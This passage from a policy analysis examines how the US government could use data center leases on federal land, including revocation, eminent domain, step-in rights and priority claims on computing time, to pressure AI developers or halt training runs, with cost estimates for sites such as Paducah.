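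These are purchasing cases, so a court would apply them to a lease only by analogy, but they suggest that a developer whose lease is revocable at will would struggle to challenge a revocation. An email in which an official threatens to revoke the lease unless the developer hires a friend's company might be enough to prove bad faith. But an official who wants the developer to delay a risky model is pursuing a public purpose, and a court might not consider that bad faith.

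A lease that lists the permitted grounds for termination protects the tenant much better. If the government can terminate only for a change in the laboratory's mission, the tenant can argue that the mission never changed and that the government therefore broke the lease, without having to prove what the officials were thinking.

A developer that wins that argument usually gets money rather than the site. Contract claims of this size against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, which generally cannot order the government to keep a tenant, so the developer would have to move out and then sue. The money for a judgment normally comes from a permanent federal fund, so the agency that evicted the tenant may not have to pay. Both facts make a threat of unlawful eviction more credible from the government than from a private landlord.

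### What the government pays

The leading case on broken federal promises is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count goodwill, an accounting asset, toward their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three institutions that brought the case. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could change the law but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its promise.

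Damages can take a long time. Glendale, the third institution, won about $381 million, but the appeals court did not uphold the award until 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the rules. A frontier developer that waited even a third as long would have lost the market for the model it was training. Damages may eventually cover the lost money, but a developer deciding whether to comply next week will care more about the delay.

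#### The sovereign acts defense

Under the sovereign acts defense, the government is not liable as a contracting party when a public and general measure that it takes as a government disrupts one of its contracts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the government's railroad administration stopped silk shipments, the price fell, and a man who had bought silk from the government lost money. The Supreme Court rejected his claim. Closer to the Army's plans is a 2008 case in which the Federal Circuit denied compensation to Conner Brothers, a builder that the Army had kept off a site at Fort Benning for about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

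If Congress limited the size of training runs nationwide, a developer at Paducah would have to stop like everyone else. The government would probably owe it nothing as landlord, though it would have to show that the limit made it impossible to keep its promise. If Congress instead canceled the data center leases on federal land, the tenant would have a strong claim, because the justices who rejected the government's defense in *Winstar* relied on the new law being aimed at the government's own contracts. A ban on large training runs only at sites the government hosts would fall between these cases, and I would not expect either side's lawyers to be confident about it.

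A tenant can reduce this uncertainty with a change-in-law clause, under which the government pays if new legislation stops the tenant from using the site. Courts interpret such promises strictly, so the clause has to be unmistakable. A government that wants to keep its freedom to regulate should be wary of signing one, because it would be promising to compensate a developer for obeying a safety law.

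#### Taking the lease by eminent domain

If the lease gives no right to terminate, the government can still take the tenant's interest by eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. It must then pay just compensation, and the amount depends partly on how secure the lease made the tenant's right to stay.

*Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973) helps tenants. A company had built a grain elevator on land leased from a railroad, and the government took the property with seven and a half years left on the lease. The government wanted to value the buildings only over those years. The Supreme Court ruled that it had to pay more, because a buyer would have expected the railroad to renew the lease, as it had for decades, and would have paid more for the buildings.

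On the same day, in *United States v. Fuller*, the Court decided against a rancher whose land was worth more because he held permits to graze cattle on federal land nearby. The government could revoke those permits, so it did not have to pay for the value they added.

A data center on revocable Army land is closer to the ranch than to the grain elevator. Its lease might have almost no market value, since a buyer would know that the Army could end it. A firm lease with a renewal option would be worth much more, although *Almota* fits it imperfectly because the landlord there was a railroad, not the government that took the land. This compensation also generally excludes lost business, so a developer would not recover profits lost because a model was delayed. The rules differ when the government takes control only temporarily.

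### Choosing the terms

In most of these choices, the more freedom the host keeps to act, the harder it is for the tenant to borrow and plan. Bidders at the Army's nine newest bases cannot negotiate the substance of the lease, so the Army has already made these choices there. At Portsmouth and Paducah, the terms may still be open.

| Term | What the host gains | What the tenant or developer gains |
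|---|---|---|
| Revocation at any time | Can act on a danger nobody foresaw, without giving a reason | Perhaps a lower rent |
| Termination only on listed grounds | Keeps the land available for real emergencies | Can contest whether the ground exists |
| Right to cure a default | Gets compliance without losing a tenant | Keeps the site by correcting the breach |
| No cure for named breaches | Can punish an untested release | Knows in advance which breaches are fatal |
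| Long notice period | Has time to find a new occupant | Can finish a run and move the chips |
| Termination payment | Attracts lenders while keeping an exit | Recovers part of its investment |
| Lender's right to replace the tenant | Rent continues after a failure | Cheaper loans |
| Non-disturbance agreement | A direct contract with the AI developer | Keeps the site if the main tenant fails |

For a host that mainly wants a developer to meet safety conditions, a few clearly written conditions with no right to cure are probably more useful than revocation at will. The developer can see exactly which breaches would lose it the site, the host doesn't have to pay compensation for enforcing the conditions, and lenders can judge the risk in advance. But officials drafting a lease in 2026 can't list every danger a model might pose in 2035, so the lease could instead refer to a safety standard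 that a named body updates, and state plainly that later versions bind the tenant. Lenders will dislike that and may ask for a cap on how much the updates can cost.

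## Calculating what an eviction threat is worth

Before a developer and the government sign a lease, an assessor can roughly estimate what an eviction would cost each of them, using the price of the buildings and equipment, the time a move would take and the terms of the lease.

### The formula

Occupants' loss = fixed property + idle equipment + training delay + site clearance − compensation

Government's loss = compensation + rent + power, jobs and taxes + deterred tenants

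Fixed property is the part of the cost of the buildings, cooling and wiring that the owner has not yet earned back and cannot take away. Idle equipment is the working life that the machines lose while they wait for a new building:

Idle equipment = purchase price × months idle ÷ working life in months

The machines sit idle for the time it takes to find or build another site, minus the notice period. If a replacement takes 24 months and the lease gives 12 months' notice, they sit idle for about 12 months.

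The loss from training delay is the profit a developer misses because its next model comes out late. It should include only profit beyond the cost of the computing time, because the loss from idle equipment already includes that cost. If a developer uses $1 billion of computing time on a model that would earn it $1.6 billion, the delay adds at most $600 million.

A generous termination payment weakens the threat of eviction, because each dollar the government pays reduces the occupants' loss by a dollar and adds a dollar to the government's own cost.

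### Paducah with numbers

Brookfield's estimate for Paducah, reported by WTOP, splits the $100 billion into about $30 billion for construction and power, which is mostly fixed property, and $70 billion for equipment.

Suppose the equipment lasts five years and loses $14 billion in value each year. An eviction that left it idle for one year would then waste $14 billion. The table shows the loss, in billions of dollars, under other assumptions about how long the equipment lasts and how long it sits idle, if all of it is new when the government evicts the developer.

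| Working life of equipment | Idle for 6 months | Idle for 1 year | Idle for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11.7 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| 5 years | 7.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 |
| 7 years | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

One year is probably too little time to relocate unless another site is already built and empty. The Army chose a developer for Dugway in March 2026 and expects first operations there in fiscal year 2029. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* reports that Portsmouth's 800-megawatt first phase should open in 2028, two years after groundbreaking. That phase would hold only about two-thirds of the 1.2 gigawatts of computing load that POWER reports for Paducah.

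According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, physical and electrical infrastructure typically makes up 30% to 50% of a data center's capital cost, so Brookfield's 30% is at the low end. At 50%, a year of idleness would waste only $10 billion of equipment life, but the occupants would have $50 billion in property they could not move.

NextEra's gas plants are fixed property but would keep their value, because they will connect to the grid and could sell power to other customers. Latitude Media puts the cost of the planned 9.2-gigawatt gas plant at Portsmouth at $33 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, Paducah's 2 gigawatts would cost about $7 billion. Subtracting that from the fixed property leaves $23 billion, which still includes NextEra's batteries. If moving took a year, an eviction just after completion would therefore cost the occupants at most about $37 billion,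 before adding the costs of training delay and site clearance and subtracting any compensation.

If the occupants thought there was a 5% chance of eviction, their expected loss would be almost $2 billion. Acting together, they should accept any demand that costs them less than that. But they would not share the loss equally, and the company the government wants to influence might bear little of it.

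### Who bears each loss

| Loss at Paducah | Who bears it first | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings | Brookfield and its lenders | Most of $23 billion when new |
| Gas plants and batteries | NextEra | Depends on sales to other customers |
| Idle equipment | Whoever owns it, not yet announced | $14 billion a year |
| Training delay | The AI developer | Depends on its other sites |
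| Site clearance | Brookfield and NextEra, for whatever each builds on the leased land | Depends on the lease |

The largest uncertainty in an AI developer's loss is who owns the equipment. In some data centers, the landlord supplies a building with power and tenants bring their own servers. A developer with its own servers would bear the $14 billion loss itself. If it rented the machines from Brookfield instead, it would stop paying when the site closed, and Brookfield would bear the loss. The developer would then face only a training delay, which it could shorten by renting machines elsewhere.

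Another company may stand between the landlord and the developer. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* describes investors' worries about neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI chips. Many sign long leases but have only short contracts with customers. Suppose a neocloud has a 15-year lease, and a developer has four months left on its contract with the neocloud when the government evicts them. The developer loses four months of computing time, and the neocloud and its lenders bear most of the other losses.

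Large tenants can also negotiate the right to end a lease early. According to DLA Piper (2025), data center leases often run for 15 to 20 years, but tenants increasingly want this right. In several cases that year, tenants used such rights or withdrew from major leases, leaving the property companies with empty buildings. An AI developer with a similar right could respond to government pressure by ending its lease, and Brookfield would then have to deal with the government.

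A guarantor could also bear part of the loss. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for the construction debt and OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth. If the government ended SB Energy's ground lease, Nvidia might have to repay lenders for buildings it never used. The government would then be in a dispute with Nvidia as well as its own tenant. The guarantee would exclude Nvidia's chips, which OpenAI might buy in a separate deal worth up to $350 billion. If the chips had a five-year life, $350 billion worth would lose $70 billion in value for each year they stood idle.

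### What the government loses

Ground rent is probably a small part of the government's loss. The campus at Paducah will occupy about 785 acres of leased land, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026). Even at an illustrative $50,000 an acre per year, the rent would be about $39 million.

Rent paid in services can be harder to give up than cash. CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports that the Army would rather have electricity, new infrastructure on the base or access to computing power than cash. If a base relied on its tenant for backup power, the Army would have to replace that power before it could evict the tenant safely.

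The number of jobs lost would depend on the timing. Evicting Brookfield during construction could put up to 8,000 people out of work, but the completed campus would have only 600 permanent jobs. The effect on electricity is less clear. Eviction might free up power for the region, but the two local cooperatives would lose a very large customer. Unless the power agreement protected them, their other members might have to cover some of the cost.

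Offshore wind gives a recent example of what the government pays to get leases back. Between March and July 2026, the Interior Department paid four groups of developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine lease areas, Latitude Media reports. The wind farms planned there would have been worth roughly $100 billion, so the government paid less than 3% of their value. But those wind farms had not been built, and the owner of a finished data center would also want payment for its buildings. Seven states sued, arguing that the payments were illegal, and the court had not ruled when Latitude Media published its article.

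Latitude Media argues that data center tenants have less protection than the wind developers, because no statute sets a formula for what the Department of Energy owes when it takes back a site. A tenant with a firm lease could still sue for damages, so the missing formula matters most to a tenant whose lease allows termination without payment.

The cost of deterring future tenants is the hardest to estimate and could be the largest. The Army is still seeking bids for its nine newest bases, and an eviction elsewhere before the January deadline would probably reduce the number of bids. The effect would depend on the reason for the eviction. If a developer lost its site for breaking a clearly written safety condition, other companies could avoid eviction by complying, but if it lost the site after criticizing the president, every company on federal land would have reason to worry.

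### How leverage changes over the life of a site

Before signing a deal, the government can only threaten to refuse it, and that threat is stronger when several developers want the same site. Smith reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping decide which AI company would get the government-controlled power at Portsmouth. A company that badly wanted that power might have accepted conditions it would have rejected elsewhere.

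The government's leverage grows as the tenant builds. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one side invests in something worth much less outside the deal and the other side can then demand better terms. The tenant is most exposed when the buildings are new and full of recently bought chips.

Paducah will probably open in stages, with the first segments due in 2028 and the whole campus in 2032, according to Investing News Network. Suppose its owner installs $14 billion of equipment at the start of each year from 2028 to 2032, and each batch lasts five years. Leaving the equipment idle for a year would waste $2.8 billion of its value in 2028, $8.4 billion in 2030 and $14 billion in 2032. If the owner bought nothing more, the loss would then fall by $2.8 billion a year and reach zero in 2037.

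Assuming that chips lose value evenly probably understates the loss from idling new ones, because the newest chips are usually the most useful for training. Suppose instead that $70 billion of equipment, all bought at once, lost a third of its value in its first year and a fifteenth in its fifth. Idling it would waste about $23 billion in the first year but less than $5 billion in the fifth.

The owner can keep the loss from eviction high by replacing old chips on site, or let it fall by putting new ones elsewhere. A developer that distrusts its host can therefore reduce the host's leverage within a few years without breaking the lease. The host can gauge whether its leverage is fading by watching where the developer sends new equipment.

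The loss on fixed property also falls as the tenant earns back its investment. If Brookfield wrote off $23 billion evenly over 20 years, half would remain after ten. According to POWER magazine, the Department of Energy's solicitation for Paducah relied partly on a legal authority that limits leases to ten years before renewal. If Brookfield wrote off the buildings over ten years instead, it would have no unrecovered cost left when the lease came up for renewal.

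### Could tenants simply go elsewhere?

The Air Force offered sites at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee and four other bases for projects that would cost at least $500 million and use at least 100 megawatts, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*. Arnold received no proposals by the May 29, 2026 deadline, which looks like good evidence that companies don't need federal land.

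The base did not explain why. Miller, in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, attributed the outcome to responses from the companies in the selection process but did not describe those responses. Sherrill, in *No AI Data Center at Arnold*, repeated the statement for local readers without adding a reason.

The National Law Review reported that developers considering the 2025 federal offers in general seemed wary of leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security, because they could find comparable private sites. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* also stated that the Air Force would neither require nor guarantee its own use of a data center there. Any of these factors, or something particular to the base such as its power supply, could have put companies off Arnold.

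Some companies may also have preferred one of the other four bases, where they would have had the same landlord. Arnold therefore shows that one federal site had little to offer in the spring of 2026, which is weak evidence about federal land in general. Other federal sites, including Fort Bliss and Paducah, did attract developers.

Even if every company had rejected federal land, that would show only that the government has little leverage before a developer signs. A bidder that walks away loses only the work it put into its bid, but a developer with a gigawatt of chips running at Paducah would need another gigawatt of powered, empty space to move them. An assessor should therefore estimate how many megawatts the developer could use elsewhere by the end of its notice period.

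The alternatives may also be getting scarcer. Around three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area in an August 2026 poll reported by Cook. The National Law Review suggests this opposition could make military bases more attractive, because local land-use rules may apply less strictly there. It adds that projects on federal land can still face local opposition, and the Army now requires data center bidders to explain how they would handle it.

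### What lenders worry about

Lenders charge for the risk of eviction from the start. If the $30 billion for construction and power at Paducah were all borrowed and the risk added one percentage point to the interest rate, the borrowers would pay an extra $300 million a year, nearly eight times the ground rent in the example above. A government that insists on revocation at will may therefore have to accept a lower rent or fewer bids, even if it never evicts anyone.

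Investors worry about other lease terms besides eviction. In *Military Data Centers*, an analysis for the investment bank Academy Securities, Gaon (2026) considers the military's 50-year terms reasonable for buildings that may become obsolete, but he warns that other properties on leased land have run into financial trouble when their leases neared expiry or the landlord raised the rent to market value. A rent review could therefore give a government a milder way than eviction to press its tenant, if the lease left it some discretion over the new rent.

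Gaon also notes that rent paid in services makes a property harder to value, and that remote data centers have no track record over a full market cycle. Location matters to lenders because they may have to find a new occupant. An empty hall near Dallas would probably fill sooner than one in the Utah desert.

Lenders' main protection could also cancel the government's power to evict. ArentFox Schiff's *Ground Lease Risks in Municipal Bond Projects* (2023) advises lenders to ask for a new lease if the old one ends for any reason. Such a clause makes sense when a borrower stops paying rent, because the lender can then bring in another tenant. But if the government ended a lease because it needed the land in an emergency, the clause would require it to lease the land straight back to the lender. A government that agrees to this should make an exception for cases where it needs the site itself.

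## When the government may step in and run the data center

If a government is worried about one training run but wants to keep its tenant, it could use a step-in right to run the data center itself instead of ending the lease. Authorities have used such rights for roads and hospitals. With a training cluster, much depends on whether the government wants to stop the training run or continue it.

### Step-in rights in infrastructure projects

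Lenders use step-in rights in project finance, where they lend to a company that exists to build and run one project and rely on the project's income for repayment. If a toll road company gets into trouble, for example, an agreement with the road authority lets the lenders take over the company's obligations and try to fix the problem before the authority cancels the contract.

A public authority steps in to deal with a danger or keep a service going. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) explains how this works in public-private partnerships, in which a company builds or runs something like a hospital for the authority.

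The sample clause in the guidance lets the authority step in if it reasonably believes it must do so because of an emergency, a serious risk to people, property or the environment, or one of its statutory duties. An optional fourth ground is an overriding public interest. The clause defines an emergency as an event that prevents normal operation and requires the emergency services. A training run that was producing a dangerous model would probably not qualify as an emergency, because the data center would be working normally and would not need the emergency services.

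The authority should give the company written notice before stepping in, if it can. The notice gives the reason, the planned action, the start date, the expected length and the likely effect on the company's work. In an emergency, the authority can act first and send the notice afterward.

The authority can take over the whole project or only the affected part. The company must provide access and staff and not interfere. It must also write the authority's rights into its contracts with other firms, which matters at a site like Paducah, where the AI developer would be a subtenant.

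Most step-ins last hours or weeks. Some French contracts set a limit, for example six months. If the authority sees no prospect of handing the project back, the World Bank suggests using the termination rules instead.

**Liability.** If the company caused the problem, it usually pays the authority's costs, and Dutch contracts add a surcharge. If it did not, the authority should leave the company no worse off, normally by paying it as if it had provided the full service, minus whatever the company saved. Some contracts also require the authority to meet the standards of a competent operator.

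The authority can hand the data center back on short notice, five business days in the sample clause, and the company then resumes work. In some Australian states, the authority must do so once the problem is over. The authority has no duty to fix the problem that led it to step in.

The World Bank also warns that a step-in right may not suit an authority that lacks the expertise to run the project and can't hire a contractor that has it. Most governments can neither run frontier AI training themselves nor hire a contractor that can.

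### What the American documents provide

The main terms of the Oak Ridge request give the government no role in running a data center. The U.S. Department of Energy offered only the use of land, with no utilities unless the two sides negotiated them, and left the tenant to finance, own, operate and eventually dismantle the project.

A step-in right could still appear in the draft ground lease attached to the request, or in the request's separate list of clauses the department might require. A bidder should search both for any right to "enter", "operate" or "perform" in the tenant's place. Leases commonly let the landlord enter and repair a leaking pipe at the tenant's expense, which is a much narrower right than running the servers.

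At Paducah and Fort Bliss, a step-in right is still something to negotiate. Until one appears in a signed lease, an assessor should assume that the government would need a statute to take over the data center.

### British Steel: control without ownership

The British government took control of a steelworks in 2025 without any such clause. Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, planned to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country able to make steel from iron ore. Parliament returned on a Saturday and approved emergency legislation that day.

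The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets ministers direct a steel company to keep using particular equipment, and to sign contracts, appoint officers or make payments for that purpose. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, ministers can do anything with the equipment that the company could do. They can enter the premises by force and demand help from anyone there or anyone who deals with the company. Refusing to help without a reasonable excuse is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

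Ministers could use these powers only to keep the equipment in safe use, and the act did not let them take the company's shares. They could recover their expenses from British Steel or its corporate group, and they had discretion over any compensation for Jingye.

The takeover was practical because the steelworkers and managers stayed, but it was still expensive. The UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2025) reports that in July 2025 officials were on site supporting the existing management team. Markson's *British Steel* (2025) reports that the business department's top official agreed with the intervention but could not vouch for its value for money or feasibility, because ministers had to act so fast. By July 2026 the business secretary put the cost at £640 million, according to InDaily's *UK nationalises British Steel in ‘public interest’* (2026).

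The government could not easily give up control of the plant. It could not agree on a sale with Jingye, as the UK government's *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership* explains, and handing the plant back would have meant letting the furnaces close. Parliament passed a second act, and on July 16, 2026, after 15 months of temporary control, the government nationalized the company (Fortune, 2026). An independent assessor will decide what Jingye should receive, though the government has indicated it could reduce or refuse payment, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership*.

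A host that stepped in to stop a dangerous training run could find it hard to hand back the site, because the danger would return if the developer still wanted to continue the run.

### Nexperia: a veto over company decisions

The Dutch government took a narrower power over Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the economics minister invoked a 1952 law on keeping goods available in emergencies, which no minister had used before. The order barred unapproved changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year (Taylor Wessing (2025)). Ordinary production continued.

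The minister could therefore stop Nexperia from moving a production line abroad, but he did not run the factories. A court, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, suspended the chief executive in October 2025 and put the voting rights of Wingtech's shares under independent administration, and both measures were still in force in February 2026, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026).

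The order also did not reach Nexperia's operations in China. The Dutch head office complained that the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions. Beijing temporarily blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and Honda had to halt production of some cars (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from that plant, the head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

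The minister suspended the order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive step after China acted to restore chip supplies. The court fight over Nexperia continued, and in November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

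The Dutch authorities controlled the head office but not the largest plant. A host government would have the opposite problem. It would control the data center, but the developer's head office, engineers and spare copies of the model would be elsewhere.

### Stopping a training run and continuing one

If the government stepped in at a finished campus like Paducah, with a frontier developer as a subtenant, it would get the halls, the cooling and perhaps the generators. It would get the chips only if their owner had agreed to the step-in right. It would still lack the developer's engineers and training software, the credentials to control the machines, and the keys to decrypt the stored data and weights.

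Stopping a training run requires much less than running the data center. The operator can disconnect the network or shut off power to the racks. The developer would lose only the progress since its last checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the partly trained model. An orderly shutdown is safer because it gives the developer time to save a checkpoint and the operator time to reduce the electricity load gradually.

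Continuing the run is much harder, although a healthy run may need little attention for a while. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. But Meta's engineers had built that software and knew what to do when it wasn't enough. If the model stopped improving, a government contractor would have to work out why from unfamiliar records and decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint.

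The developer could also lock the government out. A machine may need a decryption key when it restarts, and the developer could withhold that key if it comes from a server the developer runs elsewhere. A government that began by cutting the power might then be unable to restart the run.

| What the government wants to do | What it needs | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Control of the power or network | Possible within hours if the operator helps |
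| Keep the building running | The facility's staff or a replacement contractor | Fairly realistic, since many firms run data centers |
| Use the chips for its own work | Rights over the chips, control of the machines, its own software and staff | Possible, but probably slow |
| Continue the developer's run | The developer's engineers, software, data, credentials and keys | Unrealistic without the developer's help |

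A government's threat to halt a training run is believable, but its threat to seize the data center and finish the model is mostly a bluff. The government could plausibly finish the model if the developer cooperated, for example because the developer had gone bankrupt and wanted the government to save the project.

### What the government owes for a temporary takeover

A step-in clause should set in advance what the government will pay. If the government takes over without such a clause, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, and the Supreme Court explained how to measure it in cases about property the government took during the Second World War.

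In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the government temporarily took over part of a Chicago warehouse that the company held on a long lease. The Supreme Court ruled that General Motors should get the price of a short-term rental in a building whose tenant had to move out. That price could be well above the company's share of the long-term rent and could reflect its moving costs, but not its lost business.

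The same rule could make computing time expensive. Suppose a developer pays $2 an hour for each chip under a five-year contract, while the one-month rate is $3 an hour. If the government took 10,000 chips for 30 days, the total would be $14.4 million at the five-year rate and $21.6 million at the one-month rate.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court ruled that the government also had to pay for any lasting loss in the value of a company's customer base. The Army had run the company's Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the company, which had no other plant, could not serve its customers in the meantime. A developer that served its users from the seized site, and had no other site to serve them from, could make a similar claim. A developer that only trained models there would have a weaker case, since the delay to its next model looks more like the lost business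 in *General Motors*.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) addressed who bears the operating losses of a business the government has seized. The government had seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike and kept the companies' managers in place. Four justices thought that a government running a business should bear its losses as well as keep its profits. Justice Reed supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He would have charged the government only for losses caused by its own decisions, in this case a wage increase. The company recovered $2,241.

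The government may not owe compensation for ordering work to stop. In 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to mining metals needed for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking that required compensation, partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Courts might treat a general order to stop large training runs the same way. The government would be in a worse position if, as a landlord, it shut off one developer's power without a right to do so, because the developer could sue for breach of the lease.

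### A model clause

A host government should draft its step-in clause mainly as a way to halt training. The government could invoke it if a named independent evaluator found that a model in training had crossed a danger threshold written into the lease, or that an intruder had gained control of the cluster. The government would send the tenant and the developer a written notice with its reasons, and the developer would have six hours to save its work and stop. If it did not, the building's operator would shut down the affected machines. Government staff would enter only if the operator refused.

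The halt would last up to 14 days, and an arbitrator could extend it once, to 30 days. The operator would keep the cooling and security running, and nobody could open, copy or use the developer's weights. If the developer had broken a safety condition, it would bear the cost. Otherwise the government would pay a daily rate fixed in the lease. Paducah's equipment could lose $14 billion in value a year. At that rate, idling the whole campus would cost about $38 million a day, or $537 million for 14 days, so the clause should let the government halt one hall at a time.

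The main tenant would have to copy the clause into its contracts with the developer and the owner of the chips. Lenders would have to agree not to use their own step-in rights during the halt. If the government also wanted to continue certain work, such as a military system running on the site, the developer would have to promise separately to train a standby contractor and deposit current software and keys with a third party.

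### How the clause could fail

The six hours' notice would give the developer time to move its model. A model with two trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send in under six minutes. A full checkpoint is several times larger but could still be sent well within the six hours. The developer could then resume training at another site if it had enough free chips there. Disconnecting the network first would prevent the transfer, but that would not help if the developer already stored copies elsewhere, as a careful developer would.

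The deposited keys and software could be out of date when the government needed them, and thieves would have another place to steal them from. A company can also promise that its engineers will help, but the engineers can resign.

If the trigger for stepping in is a fixed threshold, it might miss a new kind of danger, while a phrase like "overriding public interest" would let an official halt a run for almost any reason. The cost could also stop an agency from using a well-drafted clause, since few officials have $537 million in their budget for a precaution that may prove unnecessary.

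If the developer still intends to continue the same run when the 30 days end, the government has to allow it, end the lease, or find a statute that permits a longer halt.

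## Government priority claims on computing time and electricity

A government can get computing time for its own work by writing a priority claim into a data center's lease or power contract, while the tenant's staff keep the machines running. The American military is seeking priority claims on both computing time and electricity, but some of them would give it much less than their names suggest.

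### What the Army and the Air Force want

The U.S. Army prefers rent in kind, but under the January 2026 offer that led to the Fort Bliss and Dugway selections, the tenant must pay at least the Army's appraised value of the lease in cash, services or both. Lt. Col. Marty Meiners, an Army spokesman, told CoStar that developers would be free to sell excess capacity.

What counts as "excess" depends on how the Army defines its share. If the lease gives the Army 2% of the chips, the developer can sell the other 98% on long contracts. But if the Army's share can grow with its needs, the developer's customers can't be sure of keeping the chips they use.

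The Army may want both computing time and electricity from data center deals. Marc Andersen, who runs its program for attracting private capital to bases, told a New York conference that such deals could bring classified computing capacity and surge support in national emergencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army's Marc Andersen Outlines SCI Priorities*. The contracts would still have to define an emergency and set a price for the surge support.

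The Air Force prefers cash payment, but it also wants a claim on electricity. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), which offered land at five bases, required "first right of refusal to power generation" from any plant built on the site, with no limit on when the right applies. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, a web page for Edwards Air Force Base in California, describes a right that applies during a grid outage, as does Arnold Air Force Base's page. Both pages add that the Air Force would negotiate separately for any power it took. A tenant would be safer with the outage limit written into the lease, because a web page probably won't bind the Air Force.

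### Four kinds of claim

With a fixed share, the host gets a constant part of the capacity. The developer can plan around it, so the host has little left to threaten the developer with once the lease is signed.

A right of first refusal normally lets its holder match someone else's offer before the owner sells. A developer that uses all its chips never sells computing time, so the host could never use the right. The Air Force's claim on electricity has a similar problem. During a grid outage, the plant's only customer may be its own data center, so a right to power that the plant would otherwise sell to outsiders could give the base nothing. A right to everything the plant generates would be much stronger, because it would let the base cut off the data center.

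Emergency preemption allows the host to displace existing users when a specified event occurs. This gives the host the most leverage, especially if its own officials decide whether the event has occurred.

A right to buy computing time at a set price lets the host purchase up to an agreed amount whenever it chooses. Suppose the right lets a host rent 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If the market price is $3, using the right for 30 days saves the host $7.2 million. If the market price falls to $1.50, the host would rent elsewhere. The contract must also specify whether the developer has to clear its work off the chips when the host uses the right. If the developer does, the host can interrupt a training run even when there is no emergency.

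| Claim | When the host gets capacity | Price | Effect on a developer using every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | All the time | Usually counted as rent | Has a slightly smaller cluster |
| First refusal | When the developer offers capacity to someone else | The other buyer's offer | None, because it has nothing to sell |
| Emergency preemption | When a named event occurs | Set in the lease or negotiated afterward | May have to shrink or stop a run |
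| Right to buy at a set price | When the host asks | Fixed in advance | Loses income if the market price is higher, and may lose training time |

A host government without priority rights to computing time or electricity would have to buy computing time like other customers or use a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, which authorizes rated orders.

### Two working precedents

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet has let the US military call up commercial airliners since the early 1950s. Airlines volunteer aircraft, and in return they can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The program has three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war and a national mobilization. The head of U.S. Transportation Command activates a stage with the defense secretary's approval. An airline has 24 to 48 hours after receiving a mission to get the plane ready, and its own crew flies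 it. The military pays rates it sets in advance, based on the airlines' costs.

The military has activated the fleet for only three operations: the Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, when it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. After the Gulf War, airlines complained that competitors outside the program had taken their customers while their planes were away. An AI developer could make the same complaint if the government used the developer's cluster while rivals kept training.

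FirstNet, a mobile network for police, firefighters and paramedics, is closer to the Army's exchange of land for computing power. Congress set up the authority that oversees it in 2012. The government gave AT&T use of a band of radio spectrum and up to $6.5 billion, and AT&T agreed to build and run the network for 25 years and pay the authority about $18 billion over that time. AT&T can sell its ordinary customers any capacity that emergency services aren't using.

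When a cell tower is congested, FirstNet moves ordinary users off its reserved spectrum to make room for first responders, without anyone having to declare an emergency. It doesn't drop 911 calls. Police and fire departments pay subscriptions, with no extra charge each time they displace someone.

FirstNet's automatic rule would suit a data center that answers users' questions. Each request takes seconds, so if the host took some of the chips, users would mostly notice slower answers. A training run can occupy the same chips for months, and stopping it takes some preparation, so the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, with its notice period and stages, is the better model for training.

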